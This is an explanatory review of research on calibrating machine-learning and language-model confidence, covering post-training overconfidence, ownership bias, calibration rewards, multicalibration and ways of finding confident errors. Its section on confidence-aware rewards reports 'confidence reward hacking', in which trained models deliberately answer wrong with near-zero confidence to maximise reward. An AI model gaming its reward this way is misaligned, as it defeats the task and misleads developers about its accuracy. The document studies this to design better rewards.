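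Temperature scaling helped much less on unfamiliar images. It cut the face classifier's ECE by 73% on familiar ages but by only 20% on unfamiliar ones, because the researchers had chosen the temperature using familiar faces. They also tried a higher temperature for images that a separate program flagged as novel. When they tuned this method on familiar images, the temperature usually didn't depend on novelty, because those images contained too little of it. The method beat ordinary temperature scaling once they also tuned it on some unfamiliar faces. They therefore suggest that developers collect a small validation set from a different source than the training data.

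*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) had earlier reached a similar conclusion. According to Minderer and colleagues, it found that accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution shift, and that methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily help on unfamiliar data.

Minderer and colleagues compared architectures instead of repair methods and found more encouraging results. The architectures that were best calibrated on familiar images also tended to be best calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on unfamiliar images, although the trend was the opposite on familiar images. In some newer model families, calibration declined so slowly as images became less familiar that the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger problem.

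### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

Researchers usually measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities of the words it generates, the percentage it states when asked how sure it is, or how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question.

A language model writes one *token* (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, its confidence in option B can be the probability of the token "B". Some probability goes to tokens that aren't valid answers, so *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen answer by the total for all the valid answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.1, the confidence in "yes" is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

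This works badly for longer answers, because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer but have different probabilities. Researchers can instead show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

A model generates its stated percentage as text, so the number need not match the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. It often follows human habits such as rounding. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers about life expectancy. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities the researchers examined were multiples of 5%.

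The third measure is agreement among repeated samples. If six of ten samples give the same answer, its confidence is 60%. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes more compute because the model has to answer many times. It also measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples.

For a one-token answer, agreement and token probability should be about the same, because the model draws each sample according to its token probabilities. They can differ when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose six chains of reasoning end with "so the answer is C" and four end with "so the answer is D". The model will then almost certainly repeat the letter it has just written, so the final token's probability may be 0.99 every time, even though only 60% of the samples agree on C.

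Michael and colleagues had planned to compare the calibration of token probabilities and stated percentages, but found that the models' reasoning distorted the token probabilities. They still reported a limited comparison, covering GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, in which stated percentages were often slightly better calibrated.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found instead that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated percentages in six open models that answered without reasoning first. The study used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and measured calibration on all four answer options, not only the chosen one. In the normal chat format, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22 for token probabilities and 0.61 for stated percentages.

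However, their test puts stated percentages at a disadvantage compared with the probabilities of the four option letters. Those probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, but the stated percentages can, because the researchers asked for one for each option separately. A model that always said "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75, since three of the four options are wrong. The two studies therefore don't settle which measure is better in general.

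### What post-training rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models before and after post-training, using token probabilities. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in a chat format raised ECE further, to 0.22.

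Post-training usually harms calibration, but how much depends on the model and probably on the developer's methods. After post-training and the switch to the chat format, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma 3 model, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1 model.

Xie and colleagues explain the harm by comparing what different kinds of training reward. Suppose a model's evidence supports answer A in 70% of similar questions and answer B in the other 30%. The log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, both use this loss, so they have the same optimum.

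Reinforcement learning works differently. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that chooses A with probability q earns on average:

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest when q = 1, meaning the model always chooses A. Training therefore pushes both its token probability for A and the agreement among its samples towards 100%, though it is still right only 70% of the time. This improves the model's test score but removes the information about how uncertain it should be.

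Another common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. Its loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. As with the image classifier, the loss can keep falling after the model ranks the two answers correctly.

Xie and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. More supervised fine-tuning cut its average ECE across seven benchmarks from 0.163 to 0.034, while further reinforcement learning or DPO made its confidence less reliable. This supports their account, but the fine-tuning data covered all seven benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

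Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained the model on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions that the model had written itself, its accuracy rose to 94.6%.

The argument about q applies to token probabilities and agreement. The problem with stated percentages is simpler. A reward for correctness is the same whether the model states 55% or 99%, so it doesn't train the model to state an accurate number. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" have a similar effect. Reward models, which developers train to imitate human preferences, can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others that found these models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not the answers are correct.

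*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared many reward schemes on three small models that stated their confidence with each answer. Rewarding only correctness generally produced the most overconfidence. The main exception was a model whose results were hard to interpret because it often failed to follow the required answer format.

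Still, some confidence signals remain useful after reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used different methods to train copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's next-token probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens.

The version trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident, before it began reasoning, about the problems it would get wrong. Its average AUC was 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the original model and 0.50 for guessing. Its confidence over complete solutions was much more useful, since limiting a majority vote to the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the version with supervised fine-tuning from 59.8% to 54.4%.

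These results concern how confidence ranks solutions, so they don't conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence. About half of the improvement came from a single competition, AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Still, Li and colleagues show that the timing of a confidence measurement can matter as much as the model's training.

### Ownership bias

The chat format affects confidence in another way. It marks which text came from the user and which came from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer, sometimes placing the answer in the user's message and sometimes in the model's own reply. They then asked the models how likely the answer was to be correct.

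Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, which the researchers call *ownership bias*. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 percentage points when they measured confidence by comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false", 18 points for stated percentages, and 27 points for verbal labels such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model they tested, also showed the bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

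On MMLU, "own" only means that the text appeared in the model's turn. The researchers put each of the four options there, one at a time, including options the model would never have chosen. This makes the comparison cleaner because the answers are identical in both conditions. But the format itself may have raised the models' confidence. In ordinary use, an answer appears in the model's turn because the model assigned it a high probability, so a model that relied on this pattern would be more confident in any answer placed there. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They also note that *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers.

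A simple way to counter this bias is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it, and then ask the model for its confidence in that answer. On MMLU, this lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The improvement was smaller on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and a version of MMLU without answer options.

Some of this improvement may come from lowering confidence across the board. The four options on an MMLU question are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Almost anything that lowered these totals would improve calibration. The switch makes the models less overconfident, but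 that doesn't prove they judge the user's answers more carefully.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers but were right 79% of the time. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results.

That average combines two opposite errors. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 59% accuracy. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

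People show the same *hard-easy effect*, and part of it can be a statistical artefact. Researchers often judge a question to be hard because many people or models got it wrong, and some of those errors are bad luck that the person or model could not have predicted. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem with *LifeEval*, a test where they know how hard each question is before any model answers it.

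LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the correct probability for any guess, so the researchers can check each stated probability directly instead of averaging over many right and wrong answers.

| Guess must be within | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
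|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between these two versions of the task, the actual probability rises by 82 percentage points, but the models' stated confidence rises by only 46. An average over all the questions can hide this under-adjustment, as with the X-rays from the older scanner.

Models designed to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, although the reasoning models' guesses were only slightly better. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Reasoning may help a model work out the probability, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two groups also differ in size, age and training. Some of the models may also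 have seen the life tables in their training data.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports even larger differences between models. Each of four models answered 6,000 questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
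| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

The models with the most errors looked the most overconfident, which has been compared to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves the most. The pattern can be explained without assuming that weak models are especially lacking in self-knowledge. Three of the models gave nearly everything a confidence above 95%, and if confidence hardly changes, the model with the most errors will automatically look the most overconfident.

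The data also appear to contain errors. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where random guessing would score 25%, which suggests that the scoring program misread many of its answers. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence scores, which is impossible because scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 86 can't have a standard deviation above about 35. The figures for Kimi K2 in particular shouldn't count as evidence about how well it is calibrated.

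Michael's results are more trustworthy, but developers have since replaced most of the models tested. Many of the old questions will be easy for stronger models, so those models may look better calibrated, or even underconfident. A fair comparison across generations needs questions that are equally hard for each model, or a test like LifeEval in which the correct probability is known.

### Rewards that price confidence

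If overconfidence comes from rewarding answers alone, an obvious repair is to reward accurate confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed such a method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model answers a question and states a confidence c. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training program then subtracts the Brier score:

reward for a correct answer = 1 − (1 − c)²

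reward for a wrong answer = −c²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². The second term is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

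If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with this reward, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. They call this *confidence reward hacking*.

Even a reward that includes correctness can encourage wrong answers if it puts too much weight on calibration. If the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The model therefore earns more by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being correct is below 50%.

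In Tan's experiments, this reward eliminated almost all correct answers on one mathematics dataset. Compared with training for correctness alone, it lowered accuracy on a set of reading questions from 63% to 53% for the easy questions and from 21% to 10% for the hard ones. It had almost no effect on another mathematics dataset, so a flawed reward doesn't always noticeably reduce accuracy. Damani's version kept accuracy close to that of training for correctness alone on all of these datasets.

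Tan and colleagues also prove which rewards avoid the problem. Misstating confidence must not increase the model's expected reward, and at confidence near zero, a correct answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. Damani's reward meets this second condition because it gives 0 for both. The doubled version fails it because it gives −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Many rewards pass this test, and developers can choose one that penalizes confident errors more. One of Tan's rewards gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At 99% confidence, a wrong answer scores about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under Damani's reward. Models trained with Tan's reward tended to be less confident than those trained with most of the other rewards, but on one mathematics dataset their accuracy on the easiest questions fell from 53% to 33%.

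### Teaching a model to use low confidence

Even a well-designed reward can only teach a model about the confidence levels it states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, looked at three open models before reinforcement learning. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

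Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 95% confidence in 99 of every 100 attempts and 30% in the other one. Training rewards the single attempt at 30% more highly, but one example in a hundred has little influence. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes a model towards a confidence level in proportion to how often the model already uses it. In this example, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model used the two levels equally often.

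Their solution, *CalibSFT*, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model first answers each training question 50 times. The researchers then set each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 responses are correct, the success rate is 0.4, so correct responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, but the model also learns to be more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones.

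Most questions were very easy or very hard for the model, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore chose equal numbers of examples for each target, so that training covered the whole range. They trained the model to state low confidence after wrong answers, but left out the reasoning that led to those answers so that it wouldn't learn to repeat the mistakes.

They tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods, including Damani's. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward, averaged over eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other questions. The model trained only on mathematics.

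| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59% | 0.34 | 45% | 0.47 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64% | 0.32 | 44% | 0.52 |
| Damani's reward | 65% | 0.14 | 44% | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT only | 59% | 0.14 | 46% | 0.25 |
| CalibSFT, then Damani's reward | 67% | 0.09 | 46% | 0.18 |

Damani's reward more than halved the ECE on mathematics without reducing accuracy, and adding CalibSFT lowered the ECE further. CalibSFT also lowered ECE with the other four methods, on both kinds of questions. But on its own, CalibSFT made the model's confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers outside mathematics, where the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning with Damani's reward then raised the AUC to 0.71.

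Neither repair solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs. After CalibSFT and reinforcement learning, ECE on the questions outside mathematics was still between 0.17 and 0.19 for all five methods, usually well above the figure for mathematics. The largest model Wang and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters, and Tan's had 4 billion, so it is unclear how well these methods work on the much larger models that most people use. All the rewards also depend on a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Developers can provide one for mathematics and trivia, but not for many of the questions where an overseer would most want to know how far to trust a model.

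## How do calibrated probabilities help find a model's confident errors?

Better training can reduce overconfidence, but some confident errors will remain. Calibrated probabilities help find them by giving an expected number of errors to compare with the actual number. If a model gives 500 answers with 99% confidence, about 5 should be wrong. If 60 are wrong, the model has a fault that its confidence doesn't reflect.

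### Comparing expected and observed errors

An answer's chance of being wrong is 1 minus its confidence. Adding up these chances gives the number of errors to expect in a group of answers:

expected errors = Σ (1 − confidence)

Ordinary calibration guarantees that the sum of a model's error probabilities will predict its number of errors only for the whole set of answers, or for a group chosen by confidence alone. A slice, such as all the inputs from one source, can contain far more errors than the sum predicts. A large excess shows that the model's confidence is too high for those inputs in particular.

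A developer can use this to debug a model:

1. Check the model's calibration on labelled data, and recalibrate it if necessary.
2. Run the model on a separate labelled test set and compare the expected number of errors with the actual number.
3. Repeat the comparison for slices of the test set.
4. Check any slice with a large excess on new data, in case the excess was due to chance.
5. Examine the errors in that slice, work out what caused them, fix the cause and test again.

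Suppose a model identifies road signs in photographs taken from cars. It labels 4,000 test photographs with an average confidence of 0.995, so about 4,000 × 0.005 = 20 answers should be wrong. If the errors are independent, the variance of the number of errors is the sum of confidence × (1 − confidence) over all the photographs, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5. The model makes 120 errors, about 22 standard deviations more than expected.

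Errors often aren't independent, because several photographs may show the same sign. But even if the photographs came in sets of ten that the model got either all right or all wrong, the standard deviation would rise only to 14, and chance would still not explain 120 errors.

The developer then splits the photographs by time of day. For simplicity, suppose every answer has a confidence of 0.995. The last column shows what happens if the developer uses temperature scaling on the whole test set.

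| Photographs | Number | Errors expected | Errors observed | Errors expected after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 200 | 1 | 90 | 6 |
| Day | 3,800 | 19 | 30 | 114 |
| All | 4,000 | 20 | 120 | 120 |

The night photographs make up 5% of the test set but contain 75% of the errors. The day photographs also have a small excess of errors, which may deserve attention later.

Temperature scaling would hide this problem from a developer who checks only the total. On a task with two possible answers, a temperature of about 1.52 lowers every confidence from 0.995 to 0.97, which matches the overall accuracy. The expected total is then exactly right and the ECE is 0, but the model still gets 45% of the night photographs wrong and is now underconfident about the day photographs.

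The developer could also have found the night photographs by comparing error rates, without using confidence. The expected count is more useful when some inputs are hard. Suppose the model also got 80 of 200 blurred photographs wrong, but with an average confidence of 0.6. The error rate is almost as high as at night, but 80 is exactly the number of errors expected at that confidence. A system that sends low-confidence answers to a person would catch the errors on blurred photographs but miss those made at night.

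Checking slices also reveals smaller faults. If the model had made 10 errors at night and 19 by day, the total of 29 would be only two standard deviations above the expected 20, which many developers would ignore. But with only 1 error expected at night, 10 or more would occur by chance less than one time in a million.

### Finding the right slice

The easiest slices to check are defined by information the developer already has, such as the time of day, the type of camera or the country. This works only if someone recorded the attribute that matters. The number of slices also grows quickly when attributes are combined. For example, 20 yes-or-no attributes produce 760 slices defined by two attributes.

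A search through many slices will produce false alarms. If a slice has 200 answers at 0.995 confidence, a calibrated model has about a 1.9% chance of making four or more errors in it. A search of 1,000 such slices that flags every slice with four or more errors would flag about 19 by chance. The simplest protection is to search one half of the data and check the flagged slices in the other half.

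A program can also propose the slices. For example, a developer can score each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, subtract its expected chance of error, and fit a small decision tree to the result. The tree splits the data where errors most exceed expectations, and each branch has a description such as "dark and wet".

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that groups inputs without knowing which of the model's answers are wrong. The program starts with a long list of simple patterns, each a combination of conditions on an input's features, and picks one at a time until the chosen patterns cover all the data. It favours short patterns that match similar inputs with similar confidence scores, because a model probably handles such inputs in the same way.

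The method helps only if it concentrates the errors in a few groups. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is high when errors are spread evenly. On four datasets, the entropy was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. The program also beat a standard clustering method on all four. But it can only find faults that the available features describe, so it can't separate night from day if nothing in the data distinguishes them.

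### Multicalibration

A developer can require the model's confidence to be calibrated in every group on a long list, instead of searching for one group where it is wrong. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed this requirement, called *multicalibration*, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination. A risk score can be calibrated for a whole population and still be much too high for a minority.

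The definition needs a collection C of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. Applied to a model's confidence in its own answers, it says:

|accuracy − v| ≤ α among the inputs in group S with confidence v, for every S in C and every v

The formal definition leaves out a small fraction of each group, because accuracy can't be measured reliably at a confidence level that only a few inputs received.

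The algorithm repeats one correction:

1. Round the confidences to a limited number of levels.
2. Look for a group and a confidence level where the accuracy differs from the confidence by more than α.
3. Shift the confidence of those inputs to match their accuracy.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

For the road signs, the algorithm would find the night photographs and lower the model's confidence on them from 0.995 to 0.55. It would leave confidence on the day photographs near 0.992, the model's actual accuracy on them. It has to recheck the other groups after each step, because lowering confidence on the night photographs also changes the average confidence for overlapping groups, such as photographs taken in the rain.

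The process must end because each correction lowers the Brier score. If a correction closes a gap g for a share s of the data, the score falls by s × g². For the night photographs this is 0.05 × 0.445², or about 0.01. The model's Brier score starts at about 0.03 and can't fall below 0, so if every correction closes a gap of at least 0.05 for at least 1% of the data, there can be at most about 1,200 corrections.

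*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that this is possible for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that the resulting predictor is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. A program can check a list of 1,000 groups one by one, but if C contains every group that some family of rules can describe, finding a group that needs correcting can be a difficult learning problem.

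Multicalibration also needs enough labelled data in each group at each confidence level, or the corrections will fit noise. And it doesn't make the model better at reading signs. The model still gets 45% of the night photographs wrong, but anyone who reviews answers below 0.9 confidence would now see all of them.

### What caused the errors?

An excess of errors shows where a fault is but not its cause. The labels may be wrong, the model may rely on a misleading feature, the right answer may be missing from its list of classes, or the inputs may differ from the training data.

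The labels are worth checking first, because some of the 90 "errors" may be correct answers if people couldn't read the signs in dark photographs. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) developed a method called *confident learning* that uses a model's probabilities to find wrong labels. For each class, it averages the probability that the model gives the class over all photographs with that label, and uses this average as the class's threshold.

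Suppose the model gives "speed limit 80" an average probability of 0.97 on photographs with that label. If it gives "speed limit 80" a probability of 0.99 on a photograph labelled "speed limit 30", that exceeds the 0.97 threshold, so the method counts the photograph as a probable 80 mislabelled as 30. Counting such cases for every pair of classes produces a table that estimates how often labellers confuse one class with another.

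Setting a separate threshold for each class helps when a model is more confident about some classes than others. The probabilities must come from a model that didn't train on the photographs being checked, since a network can memorize a wrong label and then predict it.

But when a model confidently disagrees with a label, either the label or the model could be wrong. Confident learning would probably flag most of the 90 night photographs in either case. Deleting flagged examples automatically could remove the evidence of the model's errors and make the model look better than it is, so a person has to check them first.

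That person should also check some of the 110 night photographs that the model apparently got right. Rechecking only the apparent errors can reveal wrong labels that count against the model but not those that count in its favour, so its measured error rate can fall but not rise. The person should label the photographs without seeing the model's answers, which might influence the labels.

If the labels are correct, the model may have learned a misleading feature. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs after removing the black cats from its training data. Most of the first confident errors they found were dogs with light fur or against light backgrounds that the network called cats. Where LIME, a program that estimates which parts of an image most influenced a prediction, found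 any important areas, the light-coloured ones were the strongest evidence for "cat".

A developer can test such an explanation by changing only the suspected feature. For the road signs, the developer could darken some daytime photographs. If the model starts to misread signs that are still legible, darkness itself is part of the cause. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something else about the night photographs.

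A model can also make confident errors because it lacks a class. Suppose road crews put up temporary signs at night, and the model has no label for them. A softmax classifier must divide all of its probability among the labels it has, so it may confidently choose the closest one. People who relabel the photographs will notice that none of the existing labels fit. Recalibration can lower the model's confidence in these answers, but the model can't get them right until the developer adds the class.

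Some methods for discovering missing classes would overlook the confident errors that those classes cause. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) deals with models whose input features are too poor to reveal that a class is missing. Its method looks for the missing class among low-confidence predictions and assumes that high-confidence ones are correct. The paper argues, perhaps correctly, that without this assumption the problem would be unsolvable unless an expert could supply exact labels from the same poor features.

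The last possibility is distribution shift. If the model trained almost entirely on daytime photographs, night photographs are unfamiliar to it, and networks often remain confident on unfamiliar inputs. The developer can check how many night photographs the training data contained, then add some, retrain the model, and see whether the excess errors disappear on new night photographs.

These causes often occur together. A classifier trained only on black dogs and lighter cats may learn to rely on colour, and it will then misclassify white dogs. This error involves both a misleading feature and a shift, and more varied training data would help with both.

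### Paying people to find errors

Everything so far required labelled data, but most of the inputs a model receives in use have no labels. Checking a random sample is a slow way to find rare errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) illustrates this with a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If the classifier catches 95% of those pages, reviewers would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed.

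Choosing the pages where the classifier is least confident finds more errors, but not confident ones. The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find pages that would fool the classifier. They redesigned the task several times. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them instantly how the classifier labelled each page. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed, so the researchers created a separate task for each kind of error.

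They also paid more for more confident errors, up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with nearly 100% confidence. The table compares the results with those from reviewers who checked a sample spread evenly over all confidence levels.

| Classifier | Share of errors, sampled pages | Share of errors, pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
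| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found had a confidence of 100%, a level at which a calibrated model would make no errors. For most of the errors in the sample, the model was nearly undecided. The researchers also trained a new model to recognize the workers' examples fairly accurately, which suggests that the errors followed patterns.

Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the percentages leave out the pages they tried and abandoned. The figures therefore don't show that paying people is cheaper per error. They also don't measure how often the classifier fails in use, because the workers were looking for failures.

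Later projects built on the idea. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* presents a method that learns simple rules approximating how a model makes its confident predictions, then gives these rules to crowd workers as challenges. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes the 2020 CATS4ML competition, which rewarded participants for finding, in a large public collection, photographs that image classifiers got wrong.

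### Letting a program choose what to check

A program can also choose which inputs a person should label next. Lakkaraju's team treated this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group of similar inputs is one machine, and a confident error is a payout. The program first requests a label for one input from each group. It then favours groups that have produced many errors, while still trying groups with few labels. It also adjusts for there being fewer errors left to find in a group as people label its inputs.

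The researchers tested this on movie reviews, factual and opinionated sentences, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. They looked only at answers with more than 65% confidence and let the program request labels for a fifth of them. In the picture test, the classifier had trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The program soon requested labels mostly for white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the classifier often labelled as cats, and rarely for white cats. The program performed better than the other bandit methods on three of the four datasets, and slightly worse than one of them on the Amazon reviews.

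Bennette and colleagues object that a calibrated model should make many errors above a threshold of 65%. If a search finds 15 errors among 50 answers with 70% confidence, it has found exactly what the model's confidence predicted. They therefore score a search with the *standardized discovery ratio*, which uses the same sum as the debugging procedure:

ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

The ratio is 1 for those 50 answers and 90 for the night photographs.

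The researchers' own method searches for unusually fragile predictions. For each image, an attack program looks for the smallest pixel change that makes the classifier give a different answer. The researchers then work out how large a change is typical at each level of confidence. If an image needs a much smaller change than is typical, the classifier may be relying on a superficial feature, so a person checks that image first. The method needs no labels or access to the classifier's internals, but it has to query the classifier many times for each image.

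The researchers tested the search on three networks, each with a different fault. The first network's training data contained no black cats. The second classified faces as male or female, and had trained on colour photographs but was tested on grey ones. The third distinguished shoes from other footwear and had trained for too long. Before searching, the researchers applied temperature scaling to all three networks so that any errors they found would reflect specific weaknesses instead of general overconfidence. They then ran each search 1,000 times on random sets of 2,000 images, labelling 50 images each time.

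On cats and dogs, after 20 labels, the new search had found four times as many errors as the model's confidence predicted, and after 50 it had found more than twice as many. Random checking and the older searches, including Lakkaraju's, found about as many errors as predicted. Checking the least confident answers found more errors in total, but still only about as many as predicted.

Recalibration worked less well for the grey faces. The network was 98% accurate on its validation images but only 81% on the grey test images, so a temperature chosen on the first set didn't suit the second. Even random checking found nearly twice as many errors as expected. The new search still did better than random checking, but some of the errors it found came from general overconfidence.

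The 1,000 runs all drew on the same three networks and test sets, so they show that the result doesn't depend on which images were sampled, but they don't show that it would hold for other models.

If the ratio for a large random sample is well above 1, the model is overconfident. A high ratio from a guided search shows that the model's confidence is too high for the kind of input the search selects. The model may still be perfectly calibrated overall, like the X-ray model that failed on images from an older scanner. If a model's confidence were right for every kind of input, no search that picked inputs before seeing their labels could reliably find more errors than expected.

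### Language models that know the right answer

Language models sometimes give a wrong answer confidently even though they can give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for these cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They asked a model each question six times in a plain format and kept only the questions it got right every time. They then asked those questions again with a different introduction, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project. They measured the model's certainty in any wrong answers by the probability of the first answer token, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, or how much the meaning varied between sampled answers.

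In Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, between 10% and 40% of wrong answers were above the researchers' threshold for certainty. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. The most confident 20% or so of one Mistral model's errors had probabilities of at least 0.5 before tuning and at least 0.9 afterwards.

The errors also occurred without the strange introductions. In a follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used 56 more natural prompts, which volunteers confirmed seemed neutral. The models still got between 4% and 11% of the questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly six times out of six. For example, a Llama model that had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal changed its answer to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

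Between 9% and 43% of these errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Together, the two ranges imply that highly certain errors affected at most about 5% of the questions a model had shown it could answer.

The researchers also tested whether the models had the knowledge by shifting their internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions they had always got wrong. The difference supports the researchers' distinction, though most errors remained in both cases.

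It's less clear that the models were overconfident. The researchers chose each threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible, and in one case it was only 0.5. Even a calibrated model makes some errors above a threshold like that, so the number of errors alone doesn't show overconfidence.

Comparing expected and observed errors for each prompt format would help show whether the format affects how reliable a model's confidence is. If the model makes the expected number of errors in the plain format but five times as many when the prompt introduces the user as a child, then that introduction has made the model overconfident.

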